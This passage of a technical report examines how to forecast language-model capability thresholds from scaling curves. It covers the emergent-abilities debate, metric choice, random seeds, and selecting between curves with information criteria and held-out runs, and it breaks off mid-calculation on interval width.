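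Estimates of the best model size are also unstable far beyond the data. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, or models of roughly 2 trillion down to 650 billion parameters. That range covers only the random error in one dataset under one equation. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) addresses the related problem of curves that fit about equally well but extrapolate differently.

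Choosing the wrong model size raises loss less than these ranges suggest, because loss changes little near the best size. If the refit is correct, a team with Gopher's compute budget that followed the original equation would train a model with 40 billion parameters when 72 billion would be best. Under the refitted equation, its loss would be 1.978 nats, compared with 1.974 at the best size. A team that chose the best size could reach 1.978 with about 11% less compute, which would save a great deal of money on a large training run.

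## Is a capability threshold in the data or in the way they were analysed?

A forecaster estimates a capability threshold by finding the compute at which the fitted curve reaches a given score. Where the curve is shallow, a small error in its height changes that estimate a lot, so a fitting error that barely matters for choosing a model size can matter a great deal for a forecast.

People use "capability threshold" for three different quantities. A crossing point is the compute at which a fitted curve reaches a stated score, such as 80%. A departure from chance is the lowest compute at which models do better than guessing. A break in slope is the compute at which the score starts to rise at a different rate. One set of models can have all three, at very different amounts of compute. Each quantity needs its own estimator.

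### Estimating each kind of threshold

To find a crossing point, the analyst fits a curve and solves it for compute. With a straight line S = a + b·log₁₀C and a target score s, the answer is

log₁₀C* = (s − a)/b

Replacing each score S with ln(S/(1 − S)) turns a logistic curve, a sigmoid running from 0 to 100%, into a straight line, so the same formula works. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, is also a crossing point, with task length in place of compute.

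Finding a departure from chance requires no target score. The analyst tests whether each model beats the guessing rate, but the resulting threshold depends on how many questions the benchmark has. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test follows a sigmoid from 25% to 100%, with its midpoint at 10²³ FLOP and a steepness of 0.5. With 100 questions, a model must score about 32% before a one-sided test at the 5% level rules out guessing, and the curve reaches 32% at 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. With 10,000 questions, 25.7% is enough, which the curve reaches at 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold is 120 times lower on the longer test, even though the models are the same. A sigmoid like this approaches the guessing rate but never reaches it, so it has no true point of departure from chance.

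For a break in slope, the analyst fits an equation that allows a change and compares it with one that does not. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use a "broken neural scaling law" with one break:

S = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here d is the compute at which the slope changes, f describes how gradual the change is, c₀ sets the slope before it and c₁ the size of the change. A search will return a value of d for any data. The logistic curve is a special case of this equation, with a = 0, c₀ = −B, c₁ = B and f = 1/B, where B is its steepness. Its d is the compute at which the score is 50%, although nothing sudden happens there. A fitted value of d is therefore evidence of a sudden change only if a smooth curve fits clearly worse.

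A crossing point can lie far beyond the largest model tested. Identifying either of the other two thresholds requires models on both sides of it, so analysts cannot locate it on a curve before models have passed it.

### Two scores and four answers

Suppose one model scores 5% at 10²² FLOP and another, trained with the same recipe, scores 20% at 10²³. An analyst wants to know how much compute is needed to score 80%. The table gives the answer for four curves that each pass exactly through both points. The probit curve is a sigmoid based on the normal distribution. In the third row, the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law, −ln S = A/C^α, the equation Krajewski and colleagues prefer.

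| Curve | Score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Compute for 80% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 54% | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Probit | 48% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Power law in log accuracy | 42% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Straight line in log compute | 35% | 10²⁷ |

The logistic calculation uses the two transformed scores, −2.94 and −1.39, and the transformed 80% target, +1.39. On this scale, the line gains 1.56 for each tenfold increase in compute and must rise 2.77 from the second model to reach the target. That takes 2.77/1.56 = 1.78 tenfold increases, so the compute required is 10^(23 + 1.78), or about 6 × 10²⁴. The straight line through the untransformed scores gains 15 percentage points per tenfold increase and has 60 points to go, so reaching 80% takes four tenfold increases.

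The answers differ by a factor of 166, and the data give no basis for choosing between them because every curve fits exactly. Data from more models would narrow the choice, but analysts would still need criteria for choosing between curves that fit about equally well. The answer also depends on the highest achievable score. If a tenth of the questions have wrong answer keys and no model can score above 90%, the logistic crossing moves from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

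Measurement error adds to this spread, and it adds most where the curve is shallow. For a small error in the height of the curve,

error in log₁₀C* ≈ error in the score ÷ slope

with the slope in points per tenfold increase in compute. The logistic curve in the example has a slope of 39 points at a score of 50%, 25 points at 80% and 7 points at 95%. If its height is wrong by 2 points, the crossing moves by a factor of 1.1 at 50% and by a factor of 1.9 at 95%. Thresholds near the top of a benchmark are thus much less certain than thresholds in the middle.

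In practice the slope is also uncertain, and extrapolation multiplies that error by the distance. With 200 test questions, a score of 20% has a standard error of 2.8 points. The logistic crossing is at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the second model's true score is 17% and at 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it is 23%, a factor of 5 apart. With the straight line, the crossings are at 1.8 × 10²⁸ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 120 apart. If the two scores had been 5% and 10%, a 95% interval for the slope would have included zero, and the crossing would have had no upper limit.

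### The claim that abilities emerge

In the early 2020s, a debate about thresholds grew out of plots in which abilities seemed to appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

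"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plotted published scores against training compute. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP clearly did better. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, no model beat guessing until Google's PaLM was scaled to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

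Each of these figures is the compute of the smallest tested model that scored above chance. The change could have come anywhere between that model and the next smaller one tested. For Word in Context, the next smaller PaLM model used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gap covers a factor of more than eight. Explaining a failure too early is also risky. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture might be why it failed on this benchmark, but a larger model of the same general type later succeeded.

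Wei and colleagues were more careful than many people who cited them. They wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data could lower it. They also warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual improvement. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, they found that the loss on the right answer fell even for small models whose scores were flat. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which allow no partial credit.

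### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric was the main cause. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is then p^L. The table shows this probability for ten-token answers.

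| Probability per token, p | All ten right, p¹⁰ | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from five to three, but the exact-match score only rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. It then climbs to 35% at p = 0.9. A short test makes the rise look even sharper. A model with p = 0.5 answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 91% chance of scoring zero.

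The group tested this account on arithmetic with four GPT-3 models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters, changing how they measured performance but not how the models behaved. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. When they kept exact-match scoring but generated many more test questions, every model scored above chance.

They then looked at BIG-Bench as a whole. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand were measured with one of two metrics, exact string match or a multiple-choice grade that is either 0 or 1. LaMDA's emergent abilities disappeared when they rescored its answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models on purpose, for example by counting a batch as correct only if the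 model classified every image in it correctly.

To find candidates automatically, they used a score from BIG-Bench that divides the total change in performance by the typical step between neighbouring models. This score also depends on the analyst's choices. A perfectly straight line through 4 evenly spaced models scores 3, and the same line through 11 scores 10, so model families of different sizes are hard to compare. They also warn about multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million), and some will show a jump by chance.

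The argument is strong for the arithmetic tasks, where Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could rescore the models' own answers. Exact match is still a useful metric when every digit matters, as in a ten-digit account number, and the steep part of the curve is real for that use. A model needs about 97.8% accuracy per token to get 80% of such numbers exactly right, and it is reasonable to forecast that crossing point. But the argument does undermine the inference that a flat score means a lack of progress. The researchers also say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their doubts concern the ones already claimed.

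### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by changing the horizontal axis to model loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on a single mix of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

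Continuous metrics did not remove this threshold on the two exams. The probability of the right answer stayed flat above a loss of 2.2 and rose below it. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain that the weaker models were only becoming less confident in wrong guesses and had not yet learned anything about the answers. Their scores were moving towards 0.75, which is the score of a model that always gives each of four options a probability of 25%. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence of gradual learning unless the analyst marks the score for uniform guessing.

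A threshold in loss is still hard to turn into a threshold in compute. Loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so the threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other developers' models. Loss also falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in the loss threshold becomes a large error in compute. Under the illustrative law with a floor of 1.7 nats and an exponent of 0.15, if the true threshold is 2.15 instead of 2.20, the removable part of the loss must shrink from 0.50 to 0.45, which takes (0.50/0.45)^(1/0.15), or about twice the compute.

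A few thresholds follow from a model's architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard type of language model, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric cannot remove this limit. But the threshold is in the number of layers, which can differ between models with the same training compute.

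In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point to a cause that neither side had considered, the random seed. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the models had learned a general method. Some seeds gave a smooth curve across model sizes and others a sudden jump. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose gradually. The clusters remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure of loss.

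Suppose that a successful run scores 80% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises evenly from 12.5% to 72.5%. A team that trains one model per size has a 27% chance of seeing its first success at the second size, a 32% chance at the third and a 22% chance at the fourth. Teams with the same recipe and the same analysis would therefore often report different thresholds without any of them making a mistake.

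Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. No model with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer learned the general method, but some models with exactly three layers and two heads per layer did. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a team with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

The evidence for large models is thinner because hundreds of full training runs would cost too much. The group took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset their final layers at random 80 times and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the scores of the model with half a billion parameters formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. The 1.5-billion model always scored at about the guessing rate or better. The models in the low cluster did not answer in the required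 format, so the split reflects format more than knowledge. The larger model also trained for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two, so size may not explain the whole difference. A literature survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some of the reported jumps but not others.

### Why multiple-choice scores drift away from compute

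A curve without jumps can still be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) examines how evaluators turn a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score. They start with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. They then convert it to a probability and divide it by the total probability of the listed options. The option with the highest share is the model's answer, which scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

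Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, the group measured how closely the result of each step correlated with compute for each question across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the probability was normalised over the listed options, only 40% of questions exceeded 0.75, and converting to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The correlations fell in the same order in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, families and statistics.

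The wrong options cause the loss of information because accuracy depends on how the model spreads probability over them. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the remaining 0.6 is split evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly when one wrong option gets all of it. To predict accuracy, an analyst must predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with compute. At a given probability for the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

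The Brier score did not help, since it also depends on the wrong options. Switching to a continuous metric can remove an apparent jump without making the score any easier to forecast, which qualifies the advice in the 2023 paper by the same lead author.

These correlations describe single questions, while a benchmark score is an average over questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that the fluctuations do not cancel in the average, because a shift of probability between two wrong options can change whether an answer is correct or have no effect. That explains why averages could be hard to predict, but one has to fit them to find out whether they are.

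### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted the plots by shape. They judged 18 of them, or 39%, to be predictable, meaning that performance was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They called nine tasks trendless and seven noisy. The trend changed direction in six tasks, and larger models did worse in another four. Only two tasks showed a breakthrough, a sudden rise like those in the emergence debate. In this collection, thresholds were a rare reason for a forecast to fail, far less common than noise or the absence of any trend.

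The horizontal axis in these plots is loss on a validation text, so the 39% does not measure how often accuracy follows compute. The analyst also chooses the validation text, and that choice can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a question-answering task, one training corpus looked better than another when the group measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

Details of the evaluation also mattered. The trend for Commonsense QA changed direction in one study but was clean in another, which used different prompts and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues also found that the software used for the 46 tasks had contained wrong answers for one of them, SIQA.

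They gave no numerical rule for "predictable". Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws?*, tested whether other observers would sort the plots the same way. Despite the title, he used OpenAI's o3 model with different prompts as the observers, and the only human judgement was the one in the original paper. With a strict prompt, o3 accepted 3 of the 46 plots as predictable. With another prompt, run twice, it accepted 24 and then 30. With a further prompt, it accepted 23. The share of tasks judged predictable therefore ranged from 7% to 65% across prompts and runs.

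This range probably overstates the disagreement among competent people. The strict prompt rejected 17 of the 18 plots that Lourie's group had accepted but passed two that they had called noisy, and it may have misread some images. Without it, the shares run from 39% to 65%. None of the prompts accepted any plot that had no trend or in which larger models did worse. Every observer rejected the same 16 plots, so at least a third of the tasks were unpredictable by any of their standards. They disagreed about how much noise or curvature a trend may have. Robertson suggests replacing visual judgement with a numerical cut-off, such as a minimum R² for a stated equation. That would make the count reproducible, though somebody would still have to justify the cut-off.

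### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion from their own training ladder. They ran 130 experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter and fitted the power law in log accuracy, −ln S = A/C^α, to each of 12 benchmarks. They first rescaled multiple-choice scores so that random guessing would score zero.

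The p^L argument leads to this equation. If a model gets each token right with probability p, then −ln p is its loss on that token, and −ln(p^L) is L times the loss. When loss falls as a power law with no floor, so does the negative logarithm of accuracy. The kind of steep rise that once looked unpredictable may therefore follow a simple curve. Krajewski and colleagues chose the equation because it matched their data, and say they cannot yet explain why it works.

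The fit used runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and was tested on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average prediction error was 2.0 percentage points. It was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. On LBPP, a programming test with low scores, an error of 1.5 points amounted to 13% of the score.

The broken scaling law had an average error of 2.5 points. It and the power law each did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the gap between their averages comes from a few large errors by the broken law, and the results don't settle which equation to use. The group also tried the common two-stage method, which predicts the loss on the right answers from compute and then accuracy from that loss. In that comparison, the two-stage forecasts were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, against 1.5 for the direct power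 law and 2.0 for the broken law. The broken law predicted less accurately than the power law even though it had matched the fitting data more closely.

These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski's group used one recipe, well-known benchmarks and compute on the horizontal axis, and they extrapolated by less than a factor of seven. They also excluded from the fit every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were noisy. This rule is sensible, but it means that the method can predict progress on a task only after models have begun to succeed, and cannot predict when that will happen. The group also reports that forecasts become reliable only above a level of compute that varies by task.

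That level also depends on the training data. When the group repeated the experiment with C4, a collection of web pages, the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. Eight of the twelve benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance, and the equation fitted those well. Results on GSM8K show how far a training recipe can move a threshold. Wei and colleagues had listed 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP as the scale at which step-by-step prompting began to help LaMDA with mathematical word problems. In Krajewski's main ladder, a tenth of the training text came from a collection of mathematical reasoning. Its largest models were trained with about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and the ratio of the absolute to the relative errors implies that the held-out models, including these, solved about 58% of the GSM8K problems.

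### What to fix before the results are in

To make claims about emergence testable, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin demand, the analyst has to write down several decisions before seeing the scores.

An analyst who reports a threshold must say which kind she means and specify what defines it. For a crossing point, that is the target score. For a departure from chance, it is the guessing rate, the number of questions and the significance level of the test. For a break in slope, it is the smooth curve used for comparison and how much better the broken curve must fit.

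The analyst should also define the ability by specifying the benchmark version, prompt format, number of answer options and scoring rule. If the scoring rule is exact match, she should record a measure that gives partial credit as well, because exact-match scores can stay flat while models improve.

A compute threshold is specific to a training recipe, so the claim must name the training data mix, the ratio of tokens to parameters and the method of counting compute. It must also state the minimum score for including a run in the fit and how many seeds the team will train at each model size. If the team can train only one seed per size, the claim should allow for the chance that this run fails where most would succeed.

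Finally, the analyst must commit to a curve, including its floor and ceiling, and to a result that would count against it. She can test the curve before anyone trains a model at the threshold. In the example with scores of 5% and 20%, the logistic curve predicts 54% at 10²⁴ FLOP and the straight line predicts 35%. Testing one model at that scale on 400 questions would easily distinguish these predictions, since the standard error would be 2.5 points. She would want about 1,600 questions to distinguish the logistic curve from the probit curve, which predicts 48%. Even if the model scored 54%, she would still be extrapolating over the last factor of six in compute before the 80% crossing.

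## How should an analyst choose between curves that fit about equally well?

An analyst who has fitted four curves to the same scores and got forecasts that differ by a factor of 166 needs a rule for choosing one, or a reason not to choose. Most rules judge a curve by how closely it matches the existing runs, with a penalty for flexibility, but a forecast depends on what the curve does beyond those runs. A better test is to fit each curve without the largest runs and check how well it predicts their scores. If several curves predict them well, the analyst should report the range of their forecasts.

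### Penalties for extra constants

A curve with more adjustable constants usually runs closer to the data, even if the extra constants capture only noise. An information criterion offsets this by adding a penalty for each constant to a measure of misfit:

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Here n is the number of runs, k is the number of constants the analyst estimates, and RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. AIC is the Akaike information criterion, AICc is a version corrected for small samples, and BIC is the Bayesian information criterion. The analyst chooses one criterion, computes it for every candidate curve, and picks the curve with the lowest value. These formulas assume independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance. The residuals must also be in the same units, so the analyst cannot directly compare a line fitted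 to accuracy with a power law fitted to the logarithm of accuracy.

The AICc penalty depends on whether the analyst counts the variance of the errors, which she also estimates, as a constant. For example, she might fit two curves for model loss to eight runs: a straight line in log compute, which has two constants, and a power law with a floor, which has three. If she counts the variance, k is 3 for the line and 4 for the power law, so the penalties are 6 + 24/4 = 12 and 8 + 40/3 = 21.3, a difference of 9.3. If she leaves it out, the penalties are 4 + 12/5 = 6.4 and 6 + 24/4 = 12, a difference of 5.6. The standard derivation counts the variance, but some statistical software does not.

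The table shows how much the power law must reduce RSS, compared with the line, to come out ahead.

| Criterion | Extra penalty, 8 runs | Reduction in RSS needed | Extra penalty, 40 runs | Reduction in RSS needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 | 22% | 2.0 | 5% |
| BIC | 2.1 | 23% | 3.7 | 9% |
| AICc, variance not counted | 5.6 | 50% | 2.3 | 6% |
| AICc, variance counted | 9.3 | 69% | 2.5 | 6% |

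Whether the analyst counts the variance as a parameter hardly matters with 40 runs, but with eight it can change which curve she picks, so she should decide in advance. Eight runs are also too few to consider a broken power law with one break. Its six constants plus the variance make k = 7, so the last term of AICc divides by zero.

Counting each checkpoint as a separate data point can leave the penalty with almost no effect. If the analyst takes 20 checkpoints from each of the eight runs, n rises to 160, and the power law needs to reduce RSS by only 1.3% to be preferred. But checkpoints from one run share the same seed and settings, so they contain much less information than 160 separate runs would.

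AIC and BIC have different aims, as *The topology of large Open Connectome networks for the human brain* (2015) explains. If the true equation is among the candidates, BIC will almost surely select it given unlimited data. AIC selects the candidate whose predictions come closest to the truth, even if none of the candidates is true. Few people believe that the candidates include the exact law of AI performance, which is an argument for AIC or AICc. The choice may matter little in practice. In simulations of power-law scaling, *Model selection for identifying power-law scaling* (2015) found that BIC tended to pick simpler equations than AICc but that the results agreed qualitatively.

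Researchers already use these criteria on scaling laws. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) used AICc to choose between four equations for how loss falls with more data. A smoothly broken power law had the lowest AICc throughout, ahead of a version with one more constant.

In other cases, the penalty doesn't affect the choice. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) compared several equations on 76 losses and chose one with 18 constants, which had the lowest AICc and BIC among the candidates of that size. The penalty is the same for every equation with 18 constants, so that comparison picked the closest fit. When the researchers repeated it on bootstrap samples, the ranking was not consistent, and they do not claim that their equation is uniquely correct.

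The penalty in an information criterion also doesn't account for equations that the analyst tried and dropped, because it counts only the constants in the final equation. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found a scaling law called Farseer by searching combinations of logarithms, powers and untransformed variables for the lowest fitting error. With three options in each of four places, there are at least 81 combinations.

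### Leaving runs out

Cross-validation measures prediction error directly. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst removes one run, fits each curve to the others, predicts the missing run and repeats this for every run. She picks the curve with the smallest average error. She doesn't have to count constants or assume how the errors are distributed. However, most of the predictions are interpolations, since all but the smallest and largest runs have neighbours on both sides.

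For example, suppose a team trains eight models, half an order of magnitude apart, from 3.2 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. With no noise, the loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.15 and a floor of 1.7 nats that no amount of compute can reach. It falls from 2.10 nats at the smallest budget to 1.82 at the largest. An analyst instead fits a straight line in log compute, which explains 97% of the variation and has a typical leave-one-out error of 0.023 nats. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the line predicts a loss of 1.64 nats, while the true value is 1.76. That error is about five times the leave-one-out error, and the predicted loss is below the floor.

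Holding out the three largest runs gives a clearer warning. A line fitted to the other five underpredicts the loss of all three, by 0.026, 0.049 and 0.076 nats in order of increasing compute. The steady growth of the errors is as informative as their size, because random noise would seldom produce it.

With some noise in the losses, an information criterion could easily lead the analyst to the wrong curve. In this example, an analyst who used AICc and counted the variance as a fitted constant would typically choose the straight line if the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.014 nats. If she did not count the variance, she would typically choose the line only above about 0.022 nats. Between those two noise levels, whether her forecast has a floor depends on which counting convention she uses.

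The largest runs are the most expensive and the most informative about the forecast, so an analyst who holds them out for testing should refit the chosen curve to all the data before using it. She must also decide how many runs to hold out. A test over a factor of two in compute provides little evidence about a forecast over a factor of 100. The Delphi suite, an open training ladder that *Ambiguous Fits* draws on, has 81 runs for fitting and seven larger ones for testing. The largest test run used about 275 times as much compute as the largest fitting run.

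Held-out runs also become less reliable as a test when they are reused. If the analyst compares ten equations on the same three runs and keeps the best, its error on those runs will tend to be lower than its error on new runs, because it was chosen partly by luck. An unbiased error estimate requires further runs that played no part in the choice.

### What happened when researchers selected by prediction

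Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed early on, in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, that the curve that fits best does not always forecast best. They pre-trained an image model on increasing amounts of data and measured its error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, with ten labelled examples per class. They then fitted power laws with a floor to the results for up to 500 million training images. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 gave the best fit, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion images.

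They then compared four equations on about 90 tasks, fitting each to the lower half of the data range and testing it on the upper half. They proposed one of the four themselves:

(e − e_∞)/(e₀ − e)^α = β·x^c

Here e is the error rate, x is the amount of data, e₀ is the error rate from random guessing, e_∞ is the floor, and c is negative. The curve reduces to a power law with a floor when α is zero, and a positive α lets it also describe the slow start before a model improves on guessing. It gave the best predictions on more than 70% of the image tasks. Its advantage was small in language modelling, and it tied with another of the four curves on BIG-Bench tasks.

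A few weeks later, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) tested a new candidate, the broken power law, on the same benchmark. It predicted best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, and the previous winner's share of the image tasks fell to 14%. A curve's win rate thus depends heavily on which other curves it is compared with. It also counts narrow and wide wins equally. Both tests covered tasks from a limited set of model families.

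Caballero and colleagues point out that a broken power law with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve. A close fit is therefore no evidence in its favour. Its forecasts have since had mixed success. In tests by Krajewski's group, it fitted accuracy more closely than a simple power law did, but its predictions were worse.

To predict a curve beyond a break, an analyst needs data from further past the break when the results are noisier. In an experiment on four-digit addition, the slope changed at a training set of about 415 examples. Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only if they included results from training sets of at least 720 examples, even though each point was an average over more than 1,000 seeds. In a noise-free simulation, which stands in for unlimited seeds, results up to about 415 examples were enough. Running more seeds would therefore reduce how far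 past the break the data must extend, but the data would still have to reach the break.

*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) shows how a short data range can mislead. It fitted four curves to 213 short records of how the number of rules grew in toy systems that discover mathematical equations. A stretched exponential had the best AIC for 49% of the records, and a power law for only 16%. On all five records of at least 200 training epochs, the best curve was a power law that levels off. The four curves fitted to the short records did not include that one, so no criterion could have selected it. Five long records from toy systems are weak evidence about language models, but with any data, a criterion can only select from the curves the analyst fits.

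Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) ran the broadest test of prediction in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected training records for 485 published language models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, always with Hoffmann's two-variable equation. In each family, they held out the largest models and predicted their loss from the smaller ones. The best error they typically achieved was about 4%, compared with an average of 18% from assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one. They doubt that anyone can do much better than 4%, because training the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%.

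Choshen and colleagues also tried borrowing the constants for model size from an earlier study, so that they could forecast from a single model in a new family. The errors varied widely with how far they extrapolated and from model to model. In the OLMo family, they used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. In Meta's OPT family, their error in predicting the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model was 37% when they started from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion.

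When the researchers fitted all the constants within one family, a single badly behaved model could ruin the forecast, and adding a larger model sometimes made it worse. They recommend using at least five models of different sizes, and the models can be small.

They also tried using cross-validation to find model sizes that were distorting the fit. They left out one size at a time, predicted it from the rest and flagged the size with the largest error. In 58% of cases, removing the flagged size harmed the final forecast more than removing any other size would have. A large error may mean that the remaining sizes are distorting the fit, rather than the one left out. The same thing happens in the noise-free example, where the smallest and largest runs have the largest leave-one-out errors. An analyst who discarded the largest run as an outlier would lose the best evidence that the curve is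 flattening.

Choshen and colleagues compared the five fitted constants of a scaling law across model families and found that three combinations of them accounted for 99.49% of the variation. The logarithm of A, for example, rose linearly with α. They suggest that the law may have fewer degrees of freedom than its equation has constants. Part of this pattern probably comes from the form of the equation. The model-size term is A/N^α, so if its value is similar across families at a typical N, a family with a larger α must also have a larger A. In either case, the number of fitted constants, k, is only a rough measure of a curve's flexibility.

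### From an error in loss to an error in compute

An error of 4% sounds small, but forecasters often want to know how much compute a given loss requires. The power law with a floor gives the conversion. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns L = E + A·C^(−γ) into

ln(L − E) = ln A − γ·ln C

A small change ΔL alters the left side by about ΔL/(L − E). The right side must change by the same amount, so

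Δln C ≈ −ΔL/(γ(L − E))

The denominator is the product of two small numbers, the exponent and the distance to the floor. With a loss of 2.1 nats, a floor of 1.7 nats and an exponent of 0.15, it is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. Lowering the loss by 0.02 nats, or about 1%, then raises ln C by 0.33, which multiplies compute by 1.4. The same reduction from a loss of 1.8 nats multiplies compute by about four, because the model is only 0.1 nats above the floor.

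For larger changes, the exact formula is safer:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

A 4% error at a loss of 2.1 nats is 0.084 nats. If the true loss is lower than the forecast by that amount, the forecast overstates the compute needed to reach the lower loss by a factor of (0.4/0.316)^(1/0.15), or almost five. A scaling law can therefore be as accurate as anyone can reasonably expect and still poorly estimate when a model will reach a given loss.

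The floor, E, is itself an estimate. If the analyst keeps the exponent at 0.15 but puts the floor at 1.9 nats instead of 1.7, lowering the loss from 2.10 to 2.08 takes twice the compute instead of 1.4 times. The published estimates of E for the Chinchilla runs cover almost exactly this range.

### Overconfidence after a choice

If an analyst picks one curve from several and then computes its error bars as if it had been the only candidate, the intervals will usually be too narrow. She might have chosen a different equation if the data had been slightly different, and an ordinary bootstrap doesn't account for this. She is also more likely to pick a curve that happens to match the noise in these particular runs, so its residuals make the noise look smaller than it is.

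She can include the choice by repeating it in every resample. Suppose a sigmoid comes out best in 60% of the resamples and predicts a score of 54% at 10²⁴ FLOP, while a straight line comes out best in the other 40% and predicts 35%. Each prediction has a standard error of 3 points. If she reports only the sigmoid, her 95% interval runs from 48% to 60%. If she keeps all the resamples, the average prediction is 46%, with a standard deviation of

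√(3² + 0.6 × 0.4 × 19²) ≈ 9.8 points

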